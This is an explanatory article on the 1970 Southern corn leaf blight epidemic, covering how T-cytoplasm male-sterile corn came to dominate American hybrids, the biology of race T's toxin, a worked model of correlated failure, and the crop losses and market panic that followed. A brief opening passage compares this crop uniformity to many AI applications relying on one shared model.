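# Crop genetic uniformity, the 1970 Southern corn leaf blight, and the comparison with shared AI systems

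## Uniformity, vulnerability and correlated failure

In 1970 a fungal disease, Southern corn leaf blight, destroyed about 15 percent of the US corn crop. The fungus, *Cochliobolus heterostrophus*, had been a minor problem in the United States until a new form appeared that was highly damaging to corn with one inherited trait, Texas male-sterile cytoplasm (T-cytoplasm). Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem*, a Purdue University account of the outbreak, estimates that 85 to 90 percent of the corn grown in 1970 carried the trait. Seed companies went back to corn without the trait, and the plant pathologist Jerald Pataky reports that two years later the average yield was 10 percent higher than ever before.

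The epidemic became a standard example of the danger of genetically uniform crops, and people who study other shared systems have also used it as a warning. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a fault in one widely used AI model can spread to every application that depends on it. However, people in both farming and computing often use "monoculture" to mean other things.

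### Monoculture, genetic uniformity and genetic vulnerability

Monoculture is the growing of one crop over a large area, regardless of how much the plants differ from one another. A county that grows only wheat is a monoculture whether its farmers plant one variety or thirty.

Plants are genetically uniform when they share the same genes, or the same version of one particular gene. A row of potatoes grown from pieces of one parent plant is genetically uniform, even though a single garden row is not a monoculture.

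The National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993) describes different ways that breeders produce uniform crops. Growers propagate bananas, apples and sugarcane from pieces of one good plant, so every descendant is a clone, or genetic copy. Wheat pollinates itself, and a modern variety usually traces back to one selected plant. Breeders make hybrid corn by crossing two inbred lines. Each plant inherits different versions of many genes from its two parents, but every plant of that hybrid carries the same combination, so the field is uniform.

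The council defined a crop as genetically vulnerable when its genes make it "uniformly susceptible to a pest, pathogen, or environment hazard", so that one cause could produce a disaster. Farmers, processors and consumers want uniformity in many traits, and the council wrote that uniformity "does not, by itself, make a crop vulnerable". A field where every plant has an effective resistance gene is as uniform as one where no plant does. Genetic variety does not guarantee safety either. The American chestnut was a genetically varied species, but an imported fungus virtually destroyed it because the trees shared a susceptibility to it. The council regarded such cases as unusual.

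Vulnerability therefore depends on uniformity in whatever trait governs susceptibility, and it grows with the area planted to crops that have that trait. This makes it hard to see in ordinary farm statistics. In figures for 1969 that the council reprinted, two varieties covered 96 percent of the land under peas, nine varieties covered half the land under wheat, and six inbred lines went into the hybrids on 71 percent of the corn land. The corn trait that mattered in 1970 was shared across varieties, so a count of varieties could not reveal it, and a ranking based on these figures would have put peas ahead of corn as a concern. The council advised tracking the area under the main varieties, the evolution of their pests, and how much the varieties rely on the same resistance genes. It conceded that data on shared genes were scarce and that the result would be a pattern of trends, not a single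 measurement.

### What an epidemic needs

Even a vulnerable crop can stay healthy for years. Plant pathologists explain why with the disease triangle, whose corners are the host, the pathogen and the environment. According to *The Disease Triangle* (Francl, 2001), an infectious plant disease requires a susceptible host, a virulent pathogen (one able to cause serious disease) and an environment that favors the disease. All three must also coincide long enough for disease to develop. Infection usually takes minutes to hours, and visible symptoms can take much longer.

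The triangle also allows for degrees. Partial resistance, a weaker pathogen or only moderately favorable weather reduces disease without preventing it. Francl notes that the scheme is peculiar to plants. A plant cannot move away from bad conditions, stores little heat and lacks the sophisticated immune system of a mammal, so its inherited genes matter more.

Bauer applied the same three conditions to the blight. In 1970 the host was T-cytoplasm corn, the pathogen was the new form of the fungus, and the weather over much of the country was warm and damp. Drought restricted the blight in the western Corn Belt. The outbreak was milder in 1971, and Bauer judged weather the most important single factor. The fungus had survived the winter in the Corn Belt and was present earlier than in 1970, and many farmers still grew T-cytoplasm corn, but cool, dry weather from mid-July to mid-August limited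 the disease. The second year is an imperfect test of the weather's effect, because farmers in most regions had also planted more resistant seed than anyone had expected.

The "new form" of the fungus that devastated T-cytoplasm corn was race T. The American Phytopathological Society's *Illustrated Glossary of Plant Pathology* defines a race as a subgroup within a species that differs from other races in its virulence, symptoms or host range, but not in its shape and structure. Two races can therefore look alike under a microscope even though one kills a variety that the other barely damages.

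A crop can become susceptible without any change in its own genes when a new race of a pathogen appears. Its resistance still works against the old pathogen population, as the National Research Council points out, although breeders call this a "breakdown" of resistance. Vulnerability therefore depends on both the crop and the pathogens around it, and a trait that has been harmless for a decade can become a liability in one season.

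### Genes that pass through the mother

So many varieties could share T-cytoplasm because its genes lie outside the cell nucleus. Most of a plant's genes are in the nucleus, and half of those come from each parent. A much smaller set is in the surrounding cytoplasm, in the mitochondria, which carry out respiration, and the plastids, which carry out photosynthesis in green tissue. In most species, offspring inherit these genes from the mother alone.

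Chung (2025), in *Cytoplasmic inheritance*, traces much of this to the way pollen forms. The developing pollen grain divides into a large cell and a small one, which later divides to make the two sperm. In most plants, plastids rarely get into the small cell, and only a limited number of mitochondria do. In many species, enzymes break down the DNA of the remaining plastids and mitochondria as the pollen matures. Egg cells are much bigger and usually keep their plastids and mitochondria. Cucumbers, however, inherit their mitochondria from the father, and *High-frequency biparental inheritance of plant mitochondria upon chilling stress* cites rare cases of plastids being inherited through the pollen in tobacco and rapeseed.

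Male sterility is one of the traits inherited this way. *Comparative analysis of mitochondrial genomes of maize CMS-S subtypes* describes cytoplasmic male sterility as an inability to produce working pollen in a plant that otherwise grows normally and can still bear seed. Seed companies wanted the trait because it spared them detasseling, which meant removing the pollen-bearing tassels by hand from the mother plants in a hybrid seed field.

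Maternal inheritance lets a breeder put T cytoplasm into a favorite line while keeping nearly all of that line's nuclear genes. The breeder fertilizes a T-cytoplasm plant with pollen from the line, then fertilizes each generation of daughters with pollen from the same line. Each cross halves the original mother's share of the nuclear genes. After six crosses that share averages 1/64, or less than 2 percent, so the plants are nearly copies of the favorite line but still have the original mother's cytoplasm. Breeders could repeat the procedure with as many lines as they liked, and the resulting hybrids could differ in most of their nuclear genes while sharing one cytoplasm.

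### Correlated failure

Correlated failure means that many units fail at the same time, or on the same cases, because they share a weakness. The effect of a shared weakness on the risk of a large loss can be calculated in the same way for fields, banks and computer programs.

Suppose each of $n$ units fails in a given year with probability $p$. Let $X_i$ equal 1 if unit $i$ fails and 0 if it survives, so the share of units that fail is $S = (X_1 + \dots + X_n)/n$. Each $X_i$ has expected value $p$, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whether or not the units fail independently. The expected share that fails is therefore $p$ in either case.

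The spread around that average is another matter. Each $X_i$ has variance $p(1-p)$. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two units, which is 0 if their failures are unrelated and 1 if they always fail or survive together. Each pair then has covariance $\rho\,p(1-p)$. Adding up the $n$ variances and the $n(n-1)$ covariances, and dividing by $n^2$, gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = p(1-p)\left[\frac{1}{n} + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\rho\right].$$

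When $\rho = 0$, only the $1/n$ term remains, so the variance shrinks toward zero as units are added. This is why insurers like large pools of unrelated risks. When $\rho > 0$, the variance never falls below $\rho\,p(1-p)$, however many units there are. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) use the same split in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, a study of AI trading agents, and call the part that remains a floor.

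In this example, a region has 100 fields, each with a 5 percent chance of failing in a given year. The correlation between fields is 0.3 if a single draw determines the outcome for every field in 30 percent of years, and each field has its own draw in the other 70 percent. The standard deviation in the table is the square root of the variance, in percentage points, and the row for $\rho = 0$ assumes fully independent fields.

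| Correlation ρ | Expected share that fails | Standard deviation | Chance that 15 or more fields fail in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 2.2 points | about 1 in 7,400 |
| 0.3 | 5% | 12.1 points | about 1 in 66 |
| 1 | 5% | 21.8 points | 1 in 20 |

The average loss is the same in every row, but correlation changes how the losses cluster. At $\rho = 1$ the region loses everything in one year out of twenty and nothing in the other nineteen, whereas independent fields would get through a year with no failures only about once in 170 years. A region with a shared weakness can therefore go many years without a loss before a bad one. Adding fields does little to reduce the variation when losses are correlated. Going from 100 to 10,000 fields cuts the standard deviation from 2.2 percentage points to 0.2 if the fields are independent, but only from 12.1 to 11.9 if the correlation is 0.3.

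Bunching matters mainly because one large loss usually hurts more than twenty small losses with the same total. If five fields in a hundred fail, the harvest from the other ninety-five can cover most of the shortfall, but if all hundred fail, there is no harvest left to cover it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) starts from the same observation about banks, that the financial system can absorb one institution's mistake as long as the others have not made it too.

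How bad the worst years can get depends not only on the correlation between fields but also on what the fields share and how it fails. Suppose the 100 fields never fail in ordinary years, but about one year in seven is bad, and in a bad year each field fails independently with a probability of about one third. The expected loss is still 5 percent and the correlation still 0.3, so the standard deviation is unchanged. Yet a total loss practically never happens in this region, while it happens about once in 67 years in the region in the table. *Model Risk in Credit Risk* (2019) calculates how wide the range can be for loans. With 100 loans, a default probability of 26.6 percent and a correlation of one sixth, the number of defaults exceeded at most 1 percent of the time could be as low as 38 or as high as 100, depending on how the defaults depend on one another.

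The formula also holds $p$ fixed, but in real crops it may change. Farmers adopt uniform varieties largely because they perform better, which can lower the chance that a field fails in an ordinary year. Over time, a pathogen can raise that chance again. The National Research Council argues that growing the same uniform varieties continuously gives pathogens more opportunity to evolve new strains. A pathogen has to overcome only one genotype in a uniform planting, compared with many in a mixed one.

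## How one cytoplasm spread through American corn, and why one fungus could kill it

Corn bears its male and female flowers on separate parts of the same plant. The tassel at the top sheds pollen, and the silks on the ears lower down catch it. A plant without its tassel can still bear seed but can't pollinate itself, and seed companies use this to make hybrids. They plant two lines in alternating groups of rows, pull the tassels from the rows that will bear the seed, and let the wind bring pollen from the other line. Every kernel on the detasseled rows is then a cross between the two lines. If a crew misses a tassel, the seed-bearing line pollinates itself, and the farmer who buys that seed gets weaker plants that yield less.

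Hybrids went from a novelty in the Corn Belt in the 1920s to the entire crop by the end of the 1930s, according to the University of Wisconsin's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025). Workers had to pull the tassels from corn plants to produce the hybrid seed.

### The cost of detasseling

Breeders make the inbred parents of a hybrid by pollinating corn with its own pollen for several generations, until the plants within a line are nearly identical. Inbreds bear little seed, but a cross between two unrelated ones is vigorous. In 1917 Donald Jones got around the low seed yield by using hybrids as the parents of other hybrids, according to *The Production of Hybrid Corn Seed Without Detasseling*, a 1951 Connecticut Agricultural Experiment Station bulletin by Jones and Mangelsdorf. In this "double cross", a breeder crosses inbred A with B and C with D, then crosses the two offspring. The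 seed for sale therefore forms on a vigorous hybrid plant instead of an inbred. Almost all commercial hybrids were double crosses until the 1960s. Living History Farm's *The Science Of Hybrids* explains that better inbreds then made a simple cross of two lines good enough.

The double cross solved the problem of seed yield but made detasseling harder, because the mother plants were now tall. By about 1950 the industry needed eight million bushels of seed a year. Jones and Mangelsdorf cite an estimate that 125,000 people pulled tassels on the peak day of the season, and one firm hired more than 20,000. One large producer called detasseling "the peskiest and most expensive part of the business of raising seed corn". In a wet summer, or when labor was short, tassels shed pollen before the crews reached them.

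Detasseling also damaged the plants, since leaves tend to come off with the tassel. In seed fields in sub-Saharan Africa, *Ms44-SPT* (2024) found that plants lost an average of 2.9 leaves each and seed yield fell by 14 percent. Jones and Mangelsdorf thought avoiding the injury could easily save several bushels of seed per acre.

The two men had been looking for an alternative, together and separately, for more than thirty years. They first considered leaving the tassels on and sorting the harvest. Crossed kernels are often slightly denser than self-pollinated ones, so Jones and Mangelsdorf floated seed in a sodium nitrate solution and diluted it step by step, but the kernels separated poorly. Crossing white corn with yellow let a photoelectric machine pick out the hybrid kernels by color, but at most a quarter of the crop was then usable as seed. Chemicals that stopped the tassels also ruined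 the leaves. Heating sprouted seeds to 130–150°F made many of the plants sterile, but the results varied too much and yields fell.

Nuclear genes for male sterility looked more promising, but most are recessive, so a sterile inbred crossed with a normal line gives fertile offspring. In a double cross, those offspring are the plants whose tassels need removing.

### A sterile plant from Texas

Cytoplasmic sterility avoids this difficulty, because a sterile mother passes it to all her offspring. The geneticist Marcus Rhoades described a case in corn in 1933, but breeders apparently lost his material. *Cytoplasmic sterility in corn*, a research note on the forms available in the 1940s, records that Paul Mangelsdorf found male-sterile plants at the Texas Agricultural Experiment Station in the mid-1930s. They appeared in the variety Mexican June and two others derived from it.

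The first attempts to use cytoplasmic sterility in corn failed. Many supposedly sterile lines shed some pollen, because certain nuclear genes, now called restorer genes, can partly or wholly cancel the cytoplasm's effect. A line could look sterile for years and then produce fertile offspring when crossed with an inbred that carried a restorer gene.

Seed companies came to prefer T-cytoplasm mainly because it made corn reliably sterile. Jones and Mangelsdorf put three sterile cytoplasms, from Texas, Brazil and the US Department of Agriculture, into the same inbreds. The Brazilian one never produced a completely sterile family, and the Texas one seemed the most thoroughly sterile of the three. *Restoration of fertility to cytoplasmic male-sterile corn* reports a wider test. Few of the 42 inbreds crossed onto T-cytoplasm plants restored fertility, whereas all 250 inbreds in an earlier trial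 had fully restored another sterile type, KyS. A mother line with KyS would have needed detasseling again after almost any cross. T-cytoplasm also stayed sterile in hot weather, according to Shike in *When the Corn Died*. Sterility that failed in a hot July would have been of little use to a company that had already stopped hiring detasseling crews.

Even with T-cytoplasm, Jones and Mangelsdorf had to remove hidden restorer genes from an inbred line, which they did by what they called paired progeny selection. They used pollen from a single normal plant of the line to fertilize both a sterile plant and the normal plant itself, then grew the two sets of offspring side by side. If the sterile plant's offspring shed no pollen and looked otherwise sound, they kept both sets; if not, they discarded both. The normal plant's offspring then supplied the pollen for the next round.

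Three to five rounds of backcrossing were enough to convert an inbred to T-cytoplasm. Moving a nuclear gene into a line takes longer, because neighboring genes on the chromosome come along with it and the breeder has to wait for recombination to separate them. With T-cytoplasm the breeder replaces the whole nucleus, so there are no neighboring genes to remove. In three generations the Connecticut station turned a sterile corn more than ten feet tall into a sterile sweet corn less than three feet tall, identical to the fertile version except for its pollen. By 1951 Jones and Mangelsdorf had converted nearly all the inbreds widely used as seed parents.

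### Getting pollen back into the farmer's field

Sterility is a problem for a crop grown for its seed. A field of entirely sterile corn produces little or no grain, whereas onion growers can use a sterile hybrid because they sell the bulb.

Seed companies had two ways to deal with this, and the quicker was to blend sterile and fertile seed. Fessenden's *Detasseling Doom*, a 1957 article about corn research at the University of Missouri, describes the usual arrangement. Out of every six mother rows, four were sterile, and the other two were the same hybrid with normal cytoplasm. Crews detasseled only those two rows, which cut the work by two-thirds, and the company mixed the harvest from all six. If the rows yielded equally, a third of the plants in the farmer's field shed pollen and fertilized the rest.

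The other way was to breed restorer genes into the father's side of the cross, so that the mother plants stayed sterile in the seed field while their offspring produced pollen. This took longer to set up but eliminated hand detasseling in the final cross. Fessenden's example is US 13, a popular double cross with four inbred parents: WF9, 38-11, L317 and Hy.

| Purpose of the cross | Mother | Father | Offspring |
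|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain the sterile inbred | WF9 with T-cytoplasm | WF9 with normal cytoplasm | WF9 with T-cytoplasm, sterile |
| Produce the mother of the final cross | WF9 with T-cytoplasm | 38-11 | Hybrid with T-cytoplasm, sterile |
| Produce the father of the final cross | L317 | Hy | Hybrid with restorer genes, fertile |
| Produce seed for farmers | WF9 × 38-11 | L317 × Hy | Four-parent hybrid with T-cytoplasm, fertile |

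The plants in the farmer's field looked normal and shed pollen, but they still had T-cytoplasm. Restorer genes let the tassel produce pollen but do not replace the cytoplasm.

In 1957, Missouri's breeders were converting old and new hybrids as fast as they could, using greenhouses and plantings in Florida to raise two generations a year. They predicted that detasseling would be obsolete within a decade. They told Fessenden that the method cut costs somewhat, but that its convenience mattered more, because producers no longer had to find people willing to work in any weather.

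They were nearly right about the timing. According to the University of Wisconsin account, most corn planted in the Corn Belt by the 1960s came from T-cytoplasm inbreds. Estimates of T cytoplasm's share in 1970 range from about 80 percent to more than 90 percent. A former research scientist at the seed company Pioneer recalled to Shike that about 80 percent of US seed was grown with it. Bauer estimated 85 to 90 percent of the corn, and Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, gives more than 85 percent of the hybrids grown. *Genetic Diversity, Conservation, and Utilization of Plant Genetic Resources* puts T-cytoplasm hybrids on more than 90 percent of the corn area. These figures count different things (seed, hybrids and land), which may explain some of the spread.

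### Many hybrids, one cytoplasm

Because cytoplasm passes only through the mother, three of the four inbred parents of US 13 contribute only nuclear genes. A company therefore had to convert just one inbred to put T-cytoplasm into every hybrid whose maternal line began with that inbred. A few popular inbreds were used in many hybrids. WF9, for instance, was a parent of all twelve hybrids that Jones and Mangelsdorf tested at one Connecticut site in 1950.

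The hybrids still differed in height, maturity and resistance to most diseases, because nuclear genes largely control these traits. In the spring of 1970, Art Hooker, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, acknowledged this variety but wrote that "the cytoplasm of the American corn crop is essentially uniform" (reprinted in Shike).

In 1951, Jones and Mangelsdorf asked whether the cytoplasm did anything besides stop pollen. They compared the height, flowering date and grain yield of sterile and fertile plants with similar nuclear genes. In the 1949 trials, the sterile plants averaged 102.2 bushels per acre and the fertile ones 102.8. In 1950, the twelve Connecticut hybrids averaged 154 bushels when made on sterile mothers and 145 when made on fertile ones. They tentatively concluded that sterility had no other major effect, although they expected careful tests to find further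 differences between cytoplasms. Their tables did not include disease. Hallauer (2024) recounts in *Donald Nelson Duvick* that Duvick, a corn breeder who later compared many pairs of hybrids in sterile and normal cytoplasm, did find some differences. Duvick attributed them partly to the cytoplasm and partly to the sterility itself, and they were small enough to require precise testing.

The difference in sensitivity to T-toxin, the poison made by race T of the blight fungus, was much larger. Comstock (1971), in *Interactions of Corn Tissues with Helminthosporium Blight Fungi*, grew corn seedlings in partly purified toxin and measured their roots. It took 16 micrograms per milliliter to halve root growth in seedlings with T-cytoplasm, and 1,360 micrograms per milliliter, about 85 times as much, in seedlings with normal cytoplasm. Comstock found no differences in tolerance among 17 lines with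 T-cytoplasm, or among 45 lines with normal cytoplasm, even though the lines in each group varied in their nuclear genes. The test covered only the toxin's effect on seedlings, so some nuclear genes may still have slowed the fungus in the field.

Comstock's seedlings also suggest that corn bred from ten times as many inbreds would have been just as sensitive to the toxin if all of them had been converted to T-cytoplasm. This complicates a popular account of the epidemic. *Hybrid Seeds in History and Historiography* quotes the activist Pat Mooney, who argued in 1979 that the many brand names had hidden the "fundamental genetic uniformity" of seed corn. American hybrids did share a small number of inbreds.

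The weakness was limited to a few sterile cytoplasms. In 1971 Hooker, his Illinois colleague Dave Smith and others exposed corn with thirty sources of cytoplasmic sterility to race T. Only four, including T-cytoplasm, were susceptible. Gracen and Grogan (1974) report in *Diversity and Suitability for Hybrid Production of Different Sources* that breeders were already substituting resistant sterile cytoplasms in commercial hybrids.

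The industry was unlucky, since a cytoplasm picked at random from the thirty tested would have had about a 13 percent chance of being susceptible. But relying on any single cytoplasm meant that nearly the whole crop would be resistant or susceptible together. Spreading production over several of the thirty would probably have left most of the corn resistant to race T. Seed companies all chose T-cytoplasm for the same reason, its dependable sterility.

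### The protein behind both traits

Mitochondria make most of a cell's ATP, the molecule that powers most of the cell's work. They pump hydrogen ions across their inner membrane, and the ions flow back through an enzyme that makes ATP. If the membrane leaks, the ions return without passing through the enzyme, and ATP production fails.

The mitochondria of T-cytoplasm corn contain *T-urf13*, a gene found in no other corn. It arose when pieces of existing mitochondrial genes joined in a new order, through at least seven rearrangements according to *The Role of Non-Coding RNAs in Cytoplasmic Male Sterility in Flowering Plants*. Most of its sequence comes from a gene that normally codes for no protein. *T-urf13* codes for a small protein, URF13, which sits in the inner mitochondrial membrane and probably crosses it three times.

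When T-toxin binds to URF13, hydrogen and calcium ions leak through the membrane, respiration falters, and the mitochondria stop coupling it to ATP production, according to *Transformation and analysis of tobacco plant var Petit havana with T-urf13 gene* (Arun, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2011). The cell dies, which helps the fungus because it feeds on plant tissue it has killed. Normal corn has no URF13 for the toxin to bind to, so the same dose does it little harm.

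Scientists worked this out over the eighteen years after the epidemic. In 1971 Miller and Koeppe showed that the toxin damaged isolated mitochondria from T-cytoplasm corn but not those from normal corn, which located the weakness but did not explain it. Ralph Dewey and colleagues described the gene in 1986. In 1988 they reported that the bacterium *E. coli* became sensitive to the toxin when it made URF13. Because the bacteria had no other corn genes, this was strong evidence that the protein alone was enough to create the weakness.

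URF13 is also tied to sterility, and the best evidence comes from plants that lost both their sterility and their sensitivity to the toxin. In 1987, Wise, Pring and Gengenbach reported that one such T-cytoplasm plant, grown from cultured cells, had a mutation that shifted the reading frame of *T-urf13*, so it could no longer make the complete protein. Breeders therefore had little prospect of removing the sensitivity from T-cytoplasm while keeping the sterility.

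How URF13 stops pollen is still unclear. The plant makes the protein in all its tissues, yet without the toxin only the mitochondria in the anthers, the pollen-producing organs, show damage. Arun and colleagues describe two possible explanations: young anthers may produce a substance that acts on URF13 as the toxin does, or URF13 may slightly impair respiration everywhere, with visible effects only in the anthers. They tried to reproduce the sterility by putting *T-urf13* into tobacco with a genetic switch that turned it on only in the anthers, but nearly all the plants were fertile. The result may be due to something particular to tobacco, but it shows that adding the gene to another species doesn't necessarily make it sterile. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *3-Hydroxypropanoic acid contributing to pollen abortion in ogura cytoplasmic male sterility*, note that URF13 and similar proteins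 poison bacteria, but that this effect has not been directly proven in plant cells.

Substances other than T-toxin also act on URF13. Methomyl, an insecticide with a quite different structure, has similar effects on T-cytoplasm corn. So does a toxin from another fungus, *Didymella zeae-maydis*, which causes yellow leaf blight. According to the Joint Genome Institute, this fungus's toxin molecules resemble T-toxin but have slightly shorter carbon chains, and they too harm only T-cytoplasm corn. *T-Toxin Virulence Genes* (Haridas, González and colleagues, 2023) points out that neither fungus acquired its toxin genes from the other. Two pathogens whose toxins act on the same protein thus appeared on American corn within a few years of each other, which makes it hard to treat the weakness of T-cytoplasm as an accident involving one unusual fungus.

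### Where race T came from

Before 1970 the only known form of the blight fungus was race O, which makes no T-toxin. Race T has roughly a million letters of DNA that race O lacks, and this extra DNA contains the toxin genes. For decades nobody could tell how the genes were arranged, because the DNA around them is so repetitive that ordinary sequencing, which reads short fragments and matches their overlaps, left them on four disconnected pieces.

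Haridas and colleagues sequenced four strains of race T and two of race O with a method that reads much longer fragments. They placed the ten known toxin genes at two sites on different chromosomes, six at one and four at the other. In fungi, the genes for a compound like this usually sit in one tight cluster, but in race T the six genes at the larger site form three pairs, more than 150,000 DNA letters apart. The ten genes take up about 30,000 of the roughly 844,000 letters at the two sites, and nearly all the rest is repeats.

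The two sites are where a pair of chromosomes broke and exchanged ends. Race O has chromosomes 6 and 12 in their original form. Race T has two hybrid chromosomes, each with a piece of both, and the additional DNA is at the joints. All four race T strains had the same exchange, with the toxin genes in the same positions, order and orientation. A rearrangement this complicated is very unlikely to have happened twice in the same way, and Haridas and colleagues conclude that race T arose once.

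Differences elsewhere in the genome support the same conclusion. Condon, Leng and colleagues (2013), in *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens*, compared field strains with a reference strain of race O, counting the places where a single letter of DNA differed. Two race T strains differed from it at about 31,000 and 34,000 places, and a race O strain at about 51,000, although one would expect the race O strain to be the closest match. The smaller counts for race T fit a young population descended from one ancestor, but three field strains are a small sample, and all the race T isolates in surviving collections date from within a few years of the epidemic.

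The source of the toxin genes is unknown. They are absent from race O and from more than fifty related species. Ten distantly related fungi have similar versions of most of the genes, grouped in single clusters, but none of these fungi produced the effects of T-toxin in a laboratory test. Haridas and colleagues think the DNA entered a race O strain from another organism, probably a fungus or something with similarly complex cells, and that later rearrangements scattered the genes.

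They cannot date the event either. Race T may have acquired the genes around the time of the epidemic, or it may have existed unnoticed for years. It appears to be less fit than race O in fields without T-cytoplasm corn, so it would have stayed rare or died out there. By the late 1960s, it had an advantage in most American cornfields because they were planted with T-cytoplasm corn.

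## The 1970 epidemic and the recovery by 1972

### From Florida to Ontario

The first report of blight in 1970 came in February from near Belle Glade, in southern Florida. By late May the disease was heavy in southern Alabama and Mississippi. By June 18 it covered all of Florida and most of Mississippi and had reached Louisiana and the Texas coast, according to Doyle, in *Corn Disease Panics Stock Market, U.S. President* (2001), an online reprint of a chapter from a 1985 book. Farmers in the Corn Belt had already planted by then, and few knew the blight was coming.

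According to Bauer, moist winds carried tremendous numbers of spores north into Kentucky, Tennessee and eastern Missouri, and later into Illinois, Indiana, Ohio and eastern Iowa. Blight appeared in Minnesota in July, on about 15 percent of the state's corn land according to Farm Progress (2020), and by late August it was in Michigan and Ontario.

The fungus needs only a thin film of water to enter a leaf. It could begin reproducing within sixty hours of landing on a plant, and Doyle gives ten days for a full generation. At that rate, the fungus could produce about eighteen generations between late February and late August. Tan spots appeared first on the lower leaves. Wind and splashing rain then spread spores to the leaves above. On very susceptible plants the spots merged, and the plant could die within two weeks. The fungus also rotted stalks, causing plants to fall over, and made ears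 moldy inside their husks.

In Heistad's *Crop seeds, part 1* (1984), a Minnesota radio report, the Iowa farmer Phil Specht recalled that a neighbor came over one hot Sunday that August to tell him the corn was dying. The two men drove around the township and found blight in every field they stopped to walk into.

The damage varied widely from place to place. A former Pioneer scientist told Shike that fields in river bottoms, or with poor drainage and little moving air, often yielded only 10 to 15 bushels an acre. Dry weather slowed the disease's spread up the eastern seaboard, and drought slowed it in the western Corn Belt. In the first half of September, humid weather made the blight worse in the southern parts of Ohio, Indiana and Illinois, while better weather farther north and west spared a large part of the crop.

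### How much of the crop was lost

Published figures for the national loss range from 15 to 25 percent of the crop, and from 700 million to more than a billion bushels. Much of the disagreement comes from comparing the 1970 harvest with different baselines.

On July 1, before the blight had reached most of the Corn Belt, the forecast yield was 83.1 bushels an acre. The December estimate of the actual yield was 71.7, which is 13.7 percent lower, though Bauer calls it a 15 percent reduction. The total harvest fell about 700 million bushels short of a forecast 4.8 billion, or 14.6 percent. Rounding may explain the difference between 13.7 and 14.6 percent, or farmers may have harvested slightly fewer acres than expected. NASA's *Corn Blight Watch Experiment Summary Report* (1974) uses nearly the same forecast, 4.82 billion bushels, and rounds the loss to 15 percent.

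Pataky's *The Corn Blight of 1970* (2020) reports that average yield fell 16 percent from 1969 to 1970. This implies a 1969 yield of about 85 bushels, slightly above the July forecast for 1970, so the two percentages are consistent. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* also puts the loss at about 16 percent, worth about $8 billion in current terms.

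The billion-bushel figure is harder to reconcile with the others. Doyle gives losses of 15 percent and 1.02 billion bushels in the same paragraph, but 1.02 billion bushels would have been 21 percent of the forecast. Heistad's totals, 20 percent and about a billion bushels, are consistent with each other. Neither writer gives a baseline. The loss in money was about a billion dollars, and someone may have misreported that figure as bushels. Shike's national figure of 25 percent is higher still. It matches an August estimate by the Illinois secretary of agriculture, but that estimate covered only Illinois.

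| What fell short | Compared with | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Yield per acre | July 1970 forecast | 13.7% |
| Total harvest | Original 1970 forecast | 14.6% |
| Yield per acre | 1969 average | 16% |
| Total harvest | Trend in county yields, 1950–1969 | About 15% |
| "A billion bushels" | No stated baseline | About 21% of the original forecast |

None of these figures measures the blight alone. Bauer's 700 million bushels includes losses from severe drought in some areas, and he does not say how much. According to the blog post *Blight is right*, Darrel Good of the University of Illinois, who studied corn yields, said that the blight caused the decline but that its effect is hard to measure separately from the weather's.

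The location of the losses suggests that the blight caused most of them. The county trends in the table are straight lines fitted to each county's yields from 1950 to 1969 and extended to 1970. On a map, the 1970 yields are far below those lines in the Southeast, where the disease was worst, and well below them in the southern Corn Belt. Yields in the northern and western Corn Belt were normal or good. A drought severe enough to explain the national loss would have reduced yields in the western Corn Belt, where Bauer places the widespread drought. However, the maps are not corrected for weather, so they cannot show what percentage of the loss each cause accounts for. Good growing conditions in the north also offset some of the blight's damage in the national average, so the average understates that damage.

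Some agricultural researchers doubt that 1970 was much of a disaster. One of them showed an audience about seventy years of American corn yields with the dates removed and asked people to pick out the blight year, and nobody could. *Blight is right* repeats the exercise with the upward trend removed. The 1970 drop becomes visible, but the 1988 drought and the 1993 floods look worse. Nationally, the blight was comparable to a bad year of weather. Its losses came on top of those from ordinary disease, which takes about 12 percent of the corn crop in an average year. Forecasts and past yields already reflect those ordinary losses. Some places also did much worse than the national average. Some southern states lost more than half their corn. Indiana's production fell by 20 percent, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) declared 64 of its counties disaster areas, according to MacDonald's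 *Corn Blight Detection and Crop Yield Forecasting*.

### The August panic and the food supply

On August 1, the USDA was still predicting a record corn crop of 4.7 billion bushels, although blight was already ruining fields across the Southeast. A week later its officials began to suggest that the disease might cut the harvest by a tenth. Then Iowa State University reported blight in Iowa. Illinois, Indiana and Iowa together grew half the nation's corn, and Chicago traders who had ignored the disease when it was in the South began to buy. On Friday, August 14, one firm handled seven million bushels, compared with about half a million on a typical busy day.

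On Monday, traders at the Chicago Board of Trade exchanged 193 million bushels of corn, a record. Futures prices for corn, wheat, oats and soybeans all rose by the most the exchange allowed in a day. Livestock prices also rose, since feed was going to cost more. That afternoon the exchange's directors raised the margin, the cash a trader needed on account to place an order, to slow the speculation. Corn futures still gained thirty cents a bushel between August 17 and 20.

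Traders had very little reliable information. Some believed the blight might destroy half the national crop. One commodities manager complained that the press had turned an estimate of about 80 million bushels for seven southern states into reported losses of 2.5 billion. The chairman of the Senate Agriculture Committee said the blight had affected no more than 5 percent of the crop. The USDA was not due to publish its crop report until September 11, and an assistant secretary ordered staff to say nothing that anyone could take for an official figure. According to MacDonald, national loss forecasts rose from a few percent in August to 15 percent by November, so the early official reassurances were about as misleading as the rumors.

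Consumers noticed much less. The shortfall was larger than a year of American corn exports, which were about 600 million bushels, but the country had surpluses from earlier harvests. By August 23 the secretary of agriculture, Clifford Hardin, had opened the government's reserves. In early September he told President Nixon that there was enough feed grain to last well into the 1971 harvest. Most corn reached American tables indirectly, as meat, milk and eggs, and farmers could feed their animals other grains. However, CPC International, a large corn processor, promptly charged more for syrup and starch. Pathologists in Illinois found that blighted stalks carried fungi that can produce aflatoxins, which are potent poisons, but nobody reported any poisoning of people or livestock.

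The farmers who lost their corn could not pass on the cost. The blight ruined about half of Melvin Pflug's 600 acres in Indiana, and he hoped to harvest enough to pay the fertilizer bill.

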